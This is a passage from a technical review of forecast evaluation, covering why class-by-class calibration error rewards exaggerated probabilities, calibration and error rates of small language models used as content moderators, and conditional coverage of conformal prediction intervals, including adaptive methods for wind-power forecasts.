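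Lerch and colleagues demonstrated the problem with 10,000 simulated outcomes. Each outcome was the sum of a predictable part, with a variance of 1/3, and an unpredictable part, with a variance of 2/3. A perfect forecaster knew the predictable part and gave the correct distribution around it. An unconditional forecaster gave the overall distribution of outcomes every time. An "extremist" knew as much as the perfect forecaster but added 2.5 to every forecast. The table shows two proper scores, for which lower is better.

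| Forecaster | Continuous ranked probability score, all cases | Log score, all cases | Continuous ranked probability score, highest 5% of outcomes | Log score, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 1.22 | 0.96 | 2.30 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.42 | 1.48 | 3.03 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 5.90 | 0.79 | 1.88 |

The extremist is by far the worst over all cases but the best on the highest outcomes. Those outcomes are high partly because of luck that nobody could have predicted. When the outcome is 2, the perfect forecaster's central prediction averages only 0.67, which is 1.33 too low. The extremist's averages 3.17, which is 1.17 too high, so it is slightly closer. When Lerch and colleagues made the unpredictable part of the outcomes small enough, the perfect forecaster did best on the extreme cases too.

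Grouping all the cases by outcome has the same problem as picking out only the extreme ones. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) shows this with supermarket sales. Suppose an item sells 6 units a day on average and the forecast is always 6. The forecast looks 4 too low on days when the shop sells 10 and 4 too high on days when it sells 2. If an item sells nothing, its forecast must look too high, since a forecast of average sales can't be below zero. A manager who wanted forecasts to match sales in every group would be asking the forecaster to predict random variation in sales.

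Tichy distinguishes the forward-looking question of what happened on average after a given forecast from the backward-looking question of what the average forecast had been before a given outcome. Calibration concerns the first. The answer to the second also depends on how often each forecast is made, so the average forecast before a given outcome need not match that outcome, even if the forecasts are perfectly calibrated.

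### A perfect forecast that fails in both classes

The same thing happens with a yes-or-no diagnosis. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 60 of every 100 people a 0.1 probability of being ill and the other 40 a 0.8 probability.

| Stated probability of illness | Ill | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6 | 54 |
| 0.8 | 32 | 8 |

In total, 38 people are ill. The model predicts "healthy" for the first row with confidence 0.9 and "ill" for the second with confidence 0.8. It is right for 90% of the people in the first row and 80% in the second, so its ECE is zero.

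Now take only the 38 ill people. For 6 of them the model predicted "healthy" with confidence 0.9, and it was always wrong, which is a gap of 0.9. For the other 32 it predicted "ill" with confidence 0.8, and it was always right, a gap of 0.2. The ECE for the ill is

(6 × 0.9 + 32 × 0.2) / 38 = 0.31

For the 62 healthy people, the same calculation gives (54 × 0.1 + 8 × 0.8) / 62 = 0.19. A reader who saw only these two figures would think the model was badly calibrated for everyone.

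Suppose the developers round the probabilities to 0 and 1. The model now claims to be certain about every patient.

| | Calibrated (0.1 and 0.8) | Rounded (0 and 1) |
|---|---|---|
| ECE, ill people | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| ECE, healthy people | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| ECE, everyone | 0 | 0.14 |
| Brier score, everyone | 0.118 | 0.140 |

Rounding improves the ECE in both classes, although it makes the overall ECE and the Brier score worse. The overall log score becomes infinite because some people with a stated probability of 0 are ill. Rounding leaves the predicted labels unchanged, and so does not make the model better at finding ill people. It only removes the information that the predictions are sometimes wrong.

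This reversal between an overall measure and a measure within groups differs from the earlier example of the drug and the gene variant. In that example, the doctor could test for the variant before prescribing, so a probability that was wrong for carriers was a defect. In this case, nobody knows who is ill when the model makes its prediction. A stated probability of 0.8 means only that 80% of the people who receive it are ill, and that is true here.

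### Why exaggeration wins

Once the outcome is fixed, the gap between confidence and correctness for one person is the absolute error of the forecast. Suppose the model gave an ill person a probability p of illness. If p is above 0.5, the prediction is right and the gap is 1 − p. If p is below 0.5, the model wrongly predicted "healthy" with confidence 1 − p, so the gap is again 1 − p. For a healthy person, the gap is p in both cases.

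Absolute error is not a proper score. If the true probability is q and the model gives p, the expected absolute error is

q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p = q + p(1 − 2q)

The expected absolute error is linear in the forecast p, so the best forecast is 1 when the true probability q is above 0.5 and 0 when q is below 0.5. At a true probability of 0.8, an honest forecast of 0.8 has an expected absolute error of 0.32, while a forecast of 1 has an expected error of 0.20. Brehmer and Gneiting (2018) use absolute error as their first example of an improper score in *Properization*.

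In the worked example, rounding reduces the total error in both classes. Among the ill, it removes an error of 0.2 for each of 32 people and adds an error of 0.1 for each of 6. Among the healthy, it removes an error of 0.1 for each of 54 people and adds an error of 0.2 for each of 8.

The true-class ECE can be smaller than the average absolute error because it averages the signed gaps in each confidence bin before taking absolute values. Confidence is below accuracy for correct predictions, whose accuracy is 1, and above it for wrong ones, whose accuracy is 0, so the gaps can offset each other. Suppose a calibrated model gives half of all people a probability of 0.2 and the other half 0.8. Every prediction has confidence 0.8, and the model is right about 80% of the ill and 80% of the healthy. The ECE is zero in both classes, although the average absolute error is 0.32. This model is no better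 calibrated than the one that gives 0.1 and 0.8. It passes because its two probabilities happen to be the same distance from 0.5 and so share a bin.

Absolute error also makes the rarer class look worse, even when the forecast is perfectly calibrated. Among people given a probability p of being ill, a share p are ill, and each has an error of 1 − p. The remaining share, 1 − p, are healthy, and each has an error of p. Both groups contribute p(1 − p), so the total error is the same for the ill and the healthy. The average error is larger for the rarer class because the same total is divided among fewer people. If 5% of people are ill, a calibrated forecast has an average absolute error 19 times as large for the ill as for the healthy.

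The stratified Brier score is harder to exploit, but it has a related weakness. Its two parts, weighted by class size, add up to the ordinary Brier score. Because that score is proper, a forecaster who misreports probabilities cannot improve both parts in expectation, but can still improve one. In the worked example, rounding improves the score for the ill from 0.162 to 0.158 and worsens the score for the healthy from 0.091 to 0.129.

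Researchers who want the classes to count equally may take the plain average of the two parts, and that average rewards distortion. Lerch and colleagues explain that a proper score becomes improper when its weight depends on the outcome. If ill people have weight w₁ and healthy people w₀, the best value to state for a true probability q is

p = w₁q / (w₁q + w₀(1 − q))

If 38% of people are ill, treating the two classes equally means weighting each ill person by 1/0.38 and each healthy person by 1/0.62. The best forecasts under these weights are 0.15 for people whose true risk is 0.1 and 0.87 for people whose true risk is 0.8, so they overstate everyone's risk.

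*Reviving Threshold-Moving* (2016) found this distortion in an experiment on 36 unbalanced datasets. It compares ensembles of decision trees trained on the natural mix of classes with ensembles trained on samples in which the rarer class was more common than in reality. The rebalanced ensembles had better Brier scores for the rarer class. However, reliability diagrams showed that the ensemble trained on the natural mix was well calibrated on 21 of the 36 datasets, while the rebalanced ensembles tended to overestimate the rarer class's probability, which was why they scored better on it. A model can get a perfect Brier score for the rarer class by giving every case a probability of 1 of belonging to that class. The paper concludes that the stratified score can be misleading.

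### The medical results reconsidered

The AF results resemble the worked example. Isotonic regression gave the ensemble of the larger network the best overall ECE but made its ECE much worse in both classes. Bench and colleagues found that the plain ensemble was overconfident and that recalibration moved its probabilities away from the extremes, which is roughly the reverse of rounding. The forecaster's dilemma could therefore explain part of the reversal.

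Only a reanalysis of the individual predictions could show how much of the reversal would remain if the recordings were grouped by something known in advance. The plain ensemble got 12% of the non-AF recordings wrong. With two classes, every wrong prediction has an absolute error of at least 0.5, so the average absolute error across all the non-AF recordings was at least 0.06. The published ECE was only 0.013, which means that right and wrong predictions offset each other in the same bins. How much they offset depends on where each prediction falls, which the published averages do not show.

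The same doubt applies to the intensive-care results. For the condition labelled "other upper respiratory disease", MedFuse had an ECE of 0.007 overall, 0.921 for patients with the condition and 0.055 for those without. A calibrated model would produce figures like the last two if about 6% of patients had the condition and it predicted "no condition" for nearly everyone. On that reading, the average stated probability was about 0.08 for patients with the condition and 0.06 for the others. The model would then be calibrated but nearly useless for finding these patients, and it would need better information, not recalibration, to improve.

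Lechuga López and colleagues tried to correct the problem by giving rare positive cases more weight in training. This lowered the ECE for patients with the condition but raised MedFuse's overall ECE from 0.021 to 0.049, as one would expect if the extra weight made the predicted risks too high.

Some evidence supports judging each true class separately. Across the 25 conditions, a higher ECE among patients with the condition went with worse results when the model kept only its confident cases. The reweighted model also did better on this test on average. The chance that a patient with the condition gets a higher stated probability than one without, averaged over different shares of retained cases, rose from 0.705 to 0.764, but Lechuga López and colleagues describe the gains as inconsistent across conditions. The correlation is also weak evidence of miscalibration, because rare conditions have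 a high ECE among patients with the condition even under a perfect forecast, and they may be harder to predict for other reasons.

### Language models as content moderators

In content moderation, a true-class ECE can closely follow a simple error rate. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, gave six fairly small open language models about 1,400 items, half harmful and half benign, from seven safety benchmarks. Each model either flagged each item or left it alone, and Hu took the model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the two options.

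| Model | Overall ECE | Harmful items missed | ECE, harmful items | Benign items flagged | ECE, benign items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.127 | 54.1% | 0.310 | 9.8% | 0.063 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.168 | 7.5% | 0.073 | 27.2% | 0.264 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.195 | 26.1% | 0.250 | 15.1% | 0.139 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.197 | 10.2% | 0.085 | 40.3% | 0.322 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.368 | 7.7% | 0.030 | 84.8% | 0.730 |
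| Qwen2.5-32B (not ranked) | 0.126 | 8.7% | 0.080 | 18.6% | 0.172 |

Hu left Qwen2.5-32B out of the main ranking because it ran at different numerical precisions on different benchmarks. Among the five ranked models, OLMo has the lowest overall ECE, but this does not make it a good moderator, because it also misses harmful content most often. Its ECE is the lowest because its confidence exceeds its 68% accuracy by less than the other models' confidence exceeds theirs.

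It would not make OLMo work well with human reviewers either. If people checked the least confident half of its decisions, 24.7% of the rest would still be wrong. For Gemma, which has a higher ECE, the figure is 8.4%.

Llama flags nearly everything, so its ECEs for each class may reveal less than they seem to. Hu describes it as almost perfectly calibrated on harmful items, but a model that flagged every item with confidence 1, regardless of content, would have an ECE of 0 on harmful items and 1 on benign ones.

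The six models rank in the same order by ECE on benign items as by false alarms. On harmful items, the ECE order matches the miss rates except that Gemma and Llama swap places, and their miss rates differ by only 0.2 percentage points. The rankings agree because most of these models are almost always very confident, and if a model's confidence is always 1, its ECE within a class equals its error rate there. Gemma comes close, with an ECE of 0.073 and a miss rate of 7.5% on harmful items. OLMo's confidence is less extreme, so its ECE on harmful items is well below its miss rate, but it is still the worst of the six on both. The class ECEs therefore add little to the error rates, which are easier to interpret.

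Recalibration can bring the stated probabilities closer to the observed accuracy without changing these errors. Hu fitted one temperature for each model and reduced the overall ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. The predicted labels stayed the same, so Llama still flagged 85% of benign items.

A language model's error rates depend on the prompt as well as the model. When Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag", OLMo went from missing 80% of the harmful items in a benchmark of moral judgments to missing 2%, while its false alarms rose from 3% to 73%. Across four models and three benchmarks, the swap reversed which type of error was more common in 4 of 12 cases.

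### Sound ways to look at each class

Error rates by class answer the concern about costs directly. Hu combines them in a formula for the average cost per item, where π is the share of harmful content and a miss costs λ times as much as a false alarm:

cost = (1 − π) × false-alarm rate + π × λ × miss rate

If 5% of content is harmful and both kinds of error are weighted equally, OLMo's expected loss is 0.120 and Qwen2.5-32B's is 0.181. If a miss is weighted ten times as heavily, OLMo's loss rises to 0.364 and Qwen2.5-32B's only to 0.220. The better choice depends on these weights, which no calibration measure includes.

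Error rates also carry over to a setting with different class frequencies, provided that the harmful and benign items are each of the same kind as before, but stated probabilities do not. On a test set that is half harmful, a correct probability of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. Where only 5% of content is harmful, the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 19, or a probability of 0.32. The same problem affects models trained on artificially balanced data, and *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* notes that their probabilities need an explicit correction. Balancing the data also does not add information about a rare class. *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* (2022) points out that a class with very few cases poses a small-sample problem however large the whole dataset is.

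If one kind of error is worse than the other, that is a reason to change the decision threshold, not the probabilities. Suppose that missing an illness is ten times as bad as treating a healthy person. Treatment is then worthwhile when 10p exceeds 1 − p, where p is the probability of illness, so the threshold is 1/11, or about 0.09. With the calibrated forecast from the worked example, a doctor would treat all 100 people, 62 of them needlessly. With the rounded forecast, the doctor would treat only the 40 people with a stated probability of 1. That leads to 8 needless treatments and 6 missed illnesses, which together are as bad as 68 needless treatments. The rounded forecast does worse because it puts the low-risk group below the threshold, even though they are still worth treating.

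To measure calibration itself, the analyst can use class-wise calibration, which groups cases by the probability given to each class. In the worked example, the calibrated forecast has a class-wise error of 0 and the rounded one has an error of 0.14, so this measure ranks them correctly. But *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey of the field, notes that a forecast that always gives the overall class frequencies also gets a perfect score, so the analyst still needs error rates or a proper score.

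Another option is to group cases by the class the model predicted. *The Confidence Trap* (2026), which studies gender bias in language models, groups examples by the true gender in one measure and by the gender the model preferred in another. Only the second grouping uses information available when the model answers.

Grouping by predicted class can reveal a failure that barely affects the overall ECE. Suppose a model correctly gives 990 people a 0.01 probability of illness and gives another 10 people a probability of 0.9, although only 5 of those 10 are ill. This gap of 0.4 adds just 0.004 to the overall ECE, but the ECE among people the model predicts to be ill is 0.4. Doctors would act on these predictions, so they would want to know about this failure.

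Analysts can also group by any condition known at the time of prediction, such as age, hospital or signal quality. Bench and colleagues mention that blood-pressure results could be divided by signal quality, and the earlier example of distorted recordings showed that this would suit AF too.

For quantities such as blood pressure, someone may care mainly about extreme values. Lerch and colleagues recommend weighting the thresholds instead of the outcomes. One version of the continuous ranked probability score does this by using only thresholds above a chosen limit and measuring how well the forecast predicted whether the outcome would exceed each one. It scores every case, including those where nothing extreme happened, so it still penalizes false alarms. In their simulation, with the limit set at the 95th percentile of outcomes, the perfect forecaster scored 0.018 and the extremist 0.575.

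Grouping by true class is sound for prediction sets. The share of ill people whose set includes "ill" is an error rate, like sensitivity, and a method can guarantee this rate for each class separately.

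## Does guaranteed coverage hold for particular cases and periods?

Conformal prediction can guarantee that a model's intervals or label sets contain the truth in a chosen share of all cases, such as 90%. This share is called marginal coverage. The guarantee does not extend to conditional coverage, which is the share among cases with given features. Intervals that contain the true value 90% of the time over a year can still miss it in half of the hard cases, or for much of a single day.

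### How split conformal prediction works

The most common version is split conformal prediction. For 90% intervals, the steps are:

1. Train a model on part of the data.
2. For each of n held-out cases, calculate a score that measures how badly the model missed. The simplest score is the absolute error, |y − ŷ|, where ŷ is the prediction and y the outcome.
3. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold q, where k is 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up.
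4. For a new case, include every value whose score would be at most q. With absolute errors, the interval is ŷ ± q.

With 99 held-out patients, k is 90. If the 90th smallest error is 12 mmHg, every new patient's interval is the predicted blood pressure plus or minus 12 mmHg.

Dubey, Bahl and colleagues (2026), in *Local Conformal Predictions for Calibrated Surrogates*, show that the guarantee follows from a counting argument. If the held-out cases and the new case are exchangeable, their order carries no information. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the sorted list, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. In general, if α is the intended share of misses, C(X) is the interval and no two scores are equal,

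1 − α ≤ P(Y in C(X)) < 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

The argument doesn't depend on the model's accuracy or the shape of its errors. A bad model's intervals are wide but still have the right coverage. With only eight held-out cases, k would be 9, more than the number of cases, so no threshold exists and the interval has to be infinite.

The 90% coverage is an average over possible held-out sets as well as new cases. With 99 held-out cases, one set may give 87% coverage and another 93% by chance. Exchangeability can also fail, as it may have for the new patients in the blood-pressure experiment. It usually fails for time series because conditions change.

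### How a 90% average can hide a failure

Suppose that 80% of patients are easy to predict, with absolute errors spread evenly from 0 to 8 mmHg. The other 20% are hard, with errors spread evenly from 0 to 20. A threshold of 10 covers all of the easy patients and half of the hard ones:

0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 50% = 90%

The guarantee holds, but a hard patient's "90%" interval is no more reliable than a coin toss.

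Dubey and colleagues found a similar failure in particle physics. They trained neural networks to approximate slow calculations used to simulate collisions at the Large Hadron Collider. In one test, the collisions produced a Z boson and a gluon, and the intervals were meant to contain the correct value 68% of the time. One network's original intervals were too wide for the common collisions, in which the two particles have a low combined mass, and too narrow for the rare high-mass ones. Conformal prediction corrected the overall coverage by narrowing all the intervals, which helped at low mass but made the high-mass intervals even less reliable.

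### Why no method can guarantee coverage at every input

No method can guarantee 90% coverage at every input, whatever the distribution of the data, and still give useful intervals. Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, credit this result to Vovk (2012), Lei and Wasserman (2014), and Foygel Barber and colleagues (2021). It applies to inputs that essentially never repeat exactly, such as continuous measurements.

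The reason is that a finite dataset cannot rule out unexpected outcomes in a very small region. Take any input x and any outcome y*, even an absurd one like a blood pressure of one million. Imagine a second world identical to the real one except in a tiny neighbourhood of x, where the outcome is always y*. Let ε be the probability that a case falls in this neighbourhood.

With n cases of data, the chance that none falls in the neighbourhood of x is at least 1 − nε. When none does, the data look exactly the same in both worlds. In the second world, the method's interval at x must include y* at least 90% of the time, so in the real world it must include y* with probability at least 0.9 − nε. The neighbourhood, and so ε, can be as small as one likes, so this probability is at least 0.9. The same argument works for every possible y*, so the average length of the interval at x is infinite.

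One method guarantees 90% coverage for each particular case, but it has no practical use because it gives the whole number line 90% of the time and an empty set the other 10%.

There are two ways around the result. One is to assume something about the data, for example that similar inputs have similar outcomes, which rules out the second world. The other is to accept a weaker guarantee, such as 90% coverage within every group that contains at least 10% of cases. Intervals with 99% marginal coverage meet this guarantee because they miss only 1% of all cases, and even if every miss fell in one such group, that group would still have at least 90% coverage. However, they would widen every patient's interval in the blood-pressure example from ±10 to ±19 mmHg.

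### Separate thresholds for groups

If the groups are known in advance, an easier solution is to run the procedure separately in each one. This method, called Mondrian conformal prediction, guarantees the chosen coverage within every group. In the example, the threshold is 7.2 mmHg for easy patients and 18 for hard ones, and both groups have 90% coverage.

Each group then needs its own held-out data, with at least nine cases for a finite 90% interval and many more for a stable threshold. Dubey and colleagues point out that failures tend to occur where data are sparse, which is also where a separate threshold is noisiest. The guarantee also applies only to each group as a whole, so if the hard patients include a few very hard ones, the threshold of 18 may still be too low for them.

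### Separate thresholds for true classes

In classification, the prediction set includes each label to which the model gives a high enough probability. A separate cut-off for each class can guarantee that 90% of the people who turn out to be ill have "ill" in their set. Nobody needs to know in advance who is ill, because the method compares each candidate label with that label's own cut-off.

Take again the perfectly calibrated forecast that gives 60 of every 100 people a 0.1 probability of illness and the other 40 a probability of 0.8. With a 90% target and plenty of held-out data, the sets are:

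| Cut-offs | Set at probability 0.1 | Set at probability 0.8 | Ill people covered | Healthy people covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for both classes | Healthy | Ill, healthy | 84% | 100% |
| One for each class | Ill, healthy | Ill, healthy | 100% | 100% |

With one cut-off, overall coverage is 94%, but the prediction sets omit the correct label for 16% of ill people. Separate cut-offs fix this by giving everyone both labels, which is no use to a doctor. This reflects a limit of the model, which cannot find 90% of the ill without flagging everyone. With an 80% target, separate cut-offs give each person a single label and cover 84% of the ill and 87% of the healthy.

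Coverage by true class is a coherent aim because, like other error rates, it does not require a stated probability to match an outcome that nobody could have known. Exaggerating the probabilities does not improve this coverage either. Rounding them to 0 and 1 improved the expected calibration error (ECE) in both classes but leaves these class-by-class sets unchanged.

However, a method can have correct conditional coverage and still cover some classes poorly, so coverage by class does not test conditional coverage. If every patient has a 5% chance of a rare disease, a set that contains only "no disease" is right 95% of the time for every kind of patient, yet it covers none of the people with the disease. Braun and colleagues give a similar example for numerical outcomes, in which a 90% interval can have correct coverage at every input and still miss all of the most extreme outcomes, because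 it is supposed to leave some outcomes out.

### Intervals whose width follows the input

Conformal prediction can also use a score that allows for difficulty. Studentised (or standardised) residuals divide each error by the model's own estimate of its typical size, σ(x):

score = |y − ŷ| / σ(x), interval = ŷ ± q × σ(x)

If the model correctly estimates that hard patients' errors are 2.5 times as large, with σ at 4 for easy patients and 10 for hard ones, the scores in both groups range from 0 to 2. The threshold is 1.8, so the intervals are ±7.2 and ±18, the same as with separate thresholds but without anyone having to define the groups. If σ is the same for everyone, the intervals return to ±10.

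Conformalized quantile regression starts from a model that directly predicts the lower and upper ends of an interval. The score is how far the outcome falls outside that interval or, if it falls inside, the negative of its distance to the nearer end. If the threshold is 3, an initial interval of 100 to 140 mmHg becomes 97 to 143. A negative threshold narrows the intervals. Unlike studentised intervals, these can extend further on one side of the central prediction than on the other.

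Both methods guarantee only marginal coverage, and their local coverage depends on how well the model has learned where errors are large. In the physics experiment, neither fixed the failure at high mass. Dubey and colleagues therefore simulated 100 new collisions in each of ten regions along the mass range, used them to calculate local thresholds, and interpolated between those thresholds. They built this local correction into the score and then applied the usual procedure, which preserved the marginal guarantee. Coverage stayed close to 68% along the mass range until the data became too sparse to judge. The method suits problems where researchers can simulate new cases on demand, which is rarely possible with patients.

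### How to measure conditional coverage

Since no guarantee is available, analysts have to check conditional coverage on test data. One measure is worst-slab coverage, the lowest coverage found in any slab that contains at least a chosen share of the cases, often 10%. A slab is the set of cases for which a weighted sum of the features, v·x, lies between two limits. To find the worst slab, the analyst tries many random directions v in the space of inputs.

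The lowest coverage found in a search can reflect chance as well as real failures, so the measure makes even perfect intervals look faulty. Braun and colleagues showed this on simulated data with eight features, only one of which affected the spread of the outcomes. They compared constant-width intervals with perfect ones on 1,500 test cases, with a coverage target of 90%.

| Measure | Ideal value | Constant-width intervals | Perfect intervals |
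|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-slab coverage | 0.90 | 0.740 | 0.790 |
| Average coverage gap over clusters of similar inputs | 0 | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| Classifier-based measure (ERT) | 0 | 0.091 | −0.005 |

The true average gap for the constant-width intervals was 0.098. Worst-slab coverage indicated a failure in both cases. Averaging over clusters did not detect the real failure, because clusters in eight dimensions mixed cases with high and low coverage.

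The third measure, the excess risk of the target coverage (ERT), turns the check into a prediction problem. Let z be 1 if the interval contains the outcome and 0 if not. A classifier h tries to predict z from the inputs. If coverage is 90% at every input, no classifier can achieve a better expected proper score than a constant forecast of 0.9, so a classifier that reliably does better reveals a failure. The version that Braun and colleagues recommend is

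ERT = average of sign(h(xᵢ) − 0.9) × (zᵢ − 0.9)

The sign is +1 where the classifier predicts coverage above the target and −1 where it predicts coverage below. In the blood-pressure example, a good classifier separates the easy patients, whose coverage is 0.10 above the target, from the hard ones, whose coverage is 0.40 below it. The ERT is then the average size of the gap, 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.16.

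The classifier must make its predictions on cases it was not trained on. A poor classifier then lowers the expected ERT, so the ERT can miss a failure but does not systematically exaggerate one. On eight real datasets, a classifier that only divided the inputs into clusters recovered on average 34% of the largest ERT any classifier found. LightGBM, a fast method that combines many decision trees, recovered 69%.

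*Conformal Prediction Assessment* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar measure, the Conditional Validity Index. It also uses a classifier trained to estimate the coverage at each input, and averages the distance between these estimates and the target. The index separates the part due to undercoverage, which is a safety problem, from the part due to overcoverage, which makes intervals wider than necessary. In the blood-pressure example each part is 0.08. The two parts are always equal when overall coverage is exactly on target.

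In four simulated settings, the index ranked nine methods in nearly the right order, with average rank correlations between 0.78 and 0.90. Zhou and colleagues recommend using at least 800 cases, half of them to train the classifier. The index's main weakness is that errors in the classifier's estimates can raise it. If true coverage is 90% everywhere but the estimates are 3 percentage points too high or too low, the index is 0.03, whereas the ERT on new cases averages zero. The index is therefore safer for comparing methods than for deciding whether one method has failed.

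### How the methods compare

Constant-width intervals usually have the worst conditional coverage. Zhou and colleagues tested several methods on nine real datasets with a 90% coverage target. On hourly bike rentals, constant-width intervals covered less than 60% of outcomes during some rush hours on warm days and more than 90% at night. Conformalized quantile regression ranked first on this dataset by the Conditional Validity Index, studentised residuals second and constant width last.

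The table shows the average interval length on four of the datasets, followed by the worst-slab coverage. Worst-slab coverage is useful only for comparing methods, because it would fall below 0.90 even for perfect intervals.

| Dataset | Constant width | Studentised residuals | Conformalized quantile regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bike rentals | 234.7; 0.735 | 182.4; 0.784 | 156.3; 0.780 |
| Health spending | 34.5; 0.442 | 23.3; 0.804 | 28.2; 0.883 |
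| Miami house prices | 0.498; 0.655 | 0.446; 0.804 | 0.523; 0.782 |
| Robot arm movement | 0.504; 0.740 | 0.473; 0.761 | 0.566; 0.772 |

Studentised intervals were shorter on average than constant-width intervals and had better worst-slab coverage on all nine datasets. Quantile regression also had better worst-slab coverage than constant-width intervals on all nine, but its intervals were longer on five. Its high worst-slab coverage for health spending is partly due to overcoverage, since its marginal coverage there was 95.5%.

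Braun and colleagues compared 13 methods on 12 datasets using the ERT. On the six datasets with a single outcome to predict, standardised residuals had the smallest estimated gap on three, and constant-width intervals had the largest on four. Conformalized quantile regression did worse than standardised residuals on all six, though the difference was negligible on one. The first place of conformalized quantile regression on the bike data therefore does not generalise.

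Better conditional coverage sometimes costs width and sometimes saves it. The blood-pressure example shows why:

| Rule | Interval, easy patients | Interval, hard patients | Average half-width | Coverage, easy | Coverage, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant width | ±10 | ±10 | 10.0 | 100% | 50% |
| Equal coverage | ±7.2 | ±18 | 9.4 | 90% | 90% |
| Narrowest on average | ±8 | ±10 | 8.4 | 100% | 50% |

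Giving easy and hard patients equal coverage requires narrower intervals on average than the constant rule, which makes every easy patient's interval 2 mmHg wider than necessary on each side. But the rule with the narrowest average interval covers hard patients less often than easy ones, because an extra mmHg of width captures more outcomes among easy patients. A developer who checks only marginal coverage and then chooses a method for its short intervals may therefore choose one that covers too few of the hard cases.

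Braun and colleagues' standardised intervals were slightly shorter than the constant-width ones on five of the six single-outcome benchmark datasets. On a dataset of taxi trips with two outcomes, standardising reduced the estimated gap from 0.027 to 0.007 but made the prediction sets about 75% larger.

### Coverage over time

Time is another scale of assessment. A grid operator plans one day at a time, so intervals that fail for a whole day can be costly even if they are reliable over the year. In a wind power example from *Local Matters* (Sanchela and Anand, 2026), a neural network's 90% intervals covered 90.2% of outcomes over 1,000 hourly steps, but only 54.7% in selected 24-hour windows.

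Picking out bad windows exaggerates the gap. If every hour independently had a 90% chance of success, the coverage of a 24-hour window would have a standard deviation of

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 24) = 0.061

or about 6 percentage points. A run of 1,000 hours contains 41 separate windows, and the worst of them would typically have about 75% coverage through luck alone. If the windows can start at any hour, the worst would be nearer 70%. Selection could thus account for 15 to 20 of the 35 points.

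Chance could hardly account for all the misses. Coverage of 54.7% means about 11 misses in 24 hours, and if misses were independent from hour to hour, the probability of at least that many in a given 24-hour window would be below 1 in 100,000. The misses must therefore cluster in time, so the local failure is real. The example does not show how common such days are.

### Adjusting the intervals as errors arrive

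Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, changes the threshold after every outcome. At step t, the method builds an interval that aims to miss a share αₜ of outcomes. It then updates this share:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here α is the long-run target (such as 0.1), errₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. A miss lowers αₜ, which widens the next interval, and a success narrows it slightly. With a target of 0.1, it takes nine successes to offset one miss.

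The long-run miss rate approaches α however the data change, without any need for exchangeability. If αₜ falls below zero, the interval becomes infinite and cannot miss, so αₜ rises again. If it exceeds one, the interval is empty and always misses, so αₜ falls. Since αₜ can never drift far, misses and successes have to balance. After T steps, the miss rate differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT)

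Sanchela and Anand used a step size of 0.001 in several of their tests. With that value and a 90% coverage target, the miss rate over T hours is guaranteed to be within 901/T of the 10% target. Guaranteeing a miss rate within one percentage point of the target would therefore take about 90,000 hours, or ten years. Actual coverage usually settles much sooner, but the guarantee does not apply to coverage on a single day.

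They also derive an exact formula for any window of w steps:

target coverage − actual coverage = (α at the start − α at the end) / (γw)

Suppose coverage on one day is 55% instead of 90%. With a step size of 0.001, α falls by only 0.35 × 0.001 × 24 = 0.0084 over the day, which raises the target coverage from 90% to about 91%. A larger step size makes the method react faster, but it also makes the widths less stable.

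Sanchela and Anand's alternative, locally adaptive conformal inference (LACI), replaces the latest error with a weighted average of past errors. The weights fall by 5% with each step into the past and are proportional to how far coverage in the preceding 24 steps was below the target. Steps at which recent coverage met the target get no weight, so the average comes entirely from periods with too many misses. This tends to make the intervals wide.

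The method was tested on nine wind, solar and hydropower datasets. The share of windows with at least 90% coverage averaged 61% for adaptive conformal inference and 72% for LACI when both used the same type of network. The table shows results for two German wind datasets, along with values calculated for forecasts in which each hour is covered or missed independently of the others. The shortfall is the average amount by which a window's coverage falls below 90%, counting windows at or above 90% as zero.

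| Forecast | Overall coverage | Windows on target | Average shortfall | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50Hertz, adaptive | 90% | 67% | 0.04 | 49.1 |
| 50Hertz, LACI | 93% | 73% | 0.03 | 55.1 |
| TransnetBW, adaptive | 90% | 62% | 0.03 | 11.8 |
| TransnetBW, LACI | 94% | 80% | 0.01 | 13.3 |
| Independent hours | 90% | 56% | 0.02 | |
| Independent hours | 93% | 77% | 0.01 | |
| Independent hours | 94% | 83% | 0.01 | |

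A window is on target only if it has no more than two misses, so even a perfectly calibrated 90% forecast has just 56% of its windows on target. Raising overall coverage to 93% increases this share to 77%. LACI's overall coverage was between 92% and 94% on eight of the nine datasets, so its wider intervals could explain the whole improvement.

The share of windows on target is also misleading, because clustering the misses can raise it. A forecast that put all its misses into a few days would meet the target on all the other days. This may be why adaptive conformal inference scores higher than the independent forecast with the same coverage. The average shortfall is more informative because it accounts for how far each window falls below target. On the 50Hertz data, LACI's shortfall is about three times what 93% coverage would give if hours were independent, which suggests that its misses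 still cluster.

A simulation with sudden changes gives better evidence that LACI reacts faster. After three abrupt increases in the noise, adaptive conformal inference covered between 70% and 72% of the next 180 outcomes, while LACI covered 86% with intervals that were 26% to 38% wider. Sanchela and Anand have not proved a long-run or local guarantee for LACI. A fairer test would give adaptive conformal inference a 93% target as well and compare how the two methods' misses cluster at the same average width.

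## How small a group can be checked with the data available?

Even a perfectly calibrated forecast can look miscalibrated in a small group of patients by chance. If the true rate is near 80%, an analyst needs about 130 independent cases to reliably detect an error of 10 percentage points in one group, and about 3,100 to detect an error of 2 percentage points. Checking many groups requires more cases.

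### The noise floor

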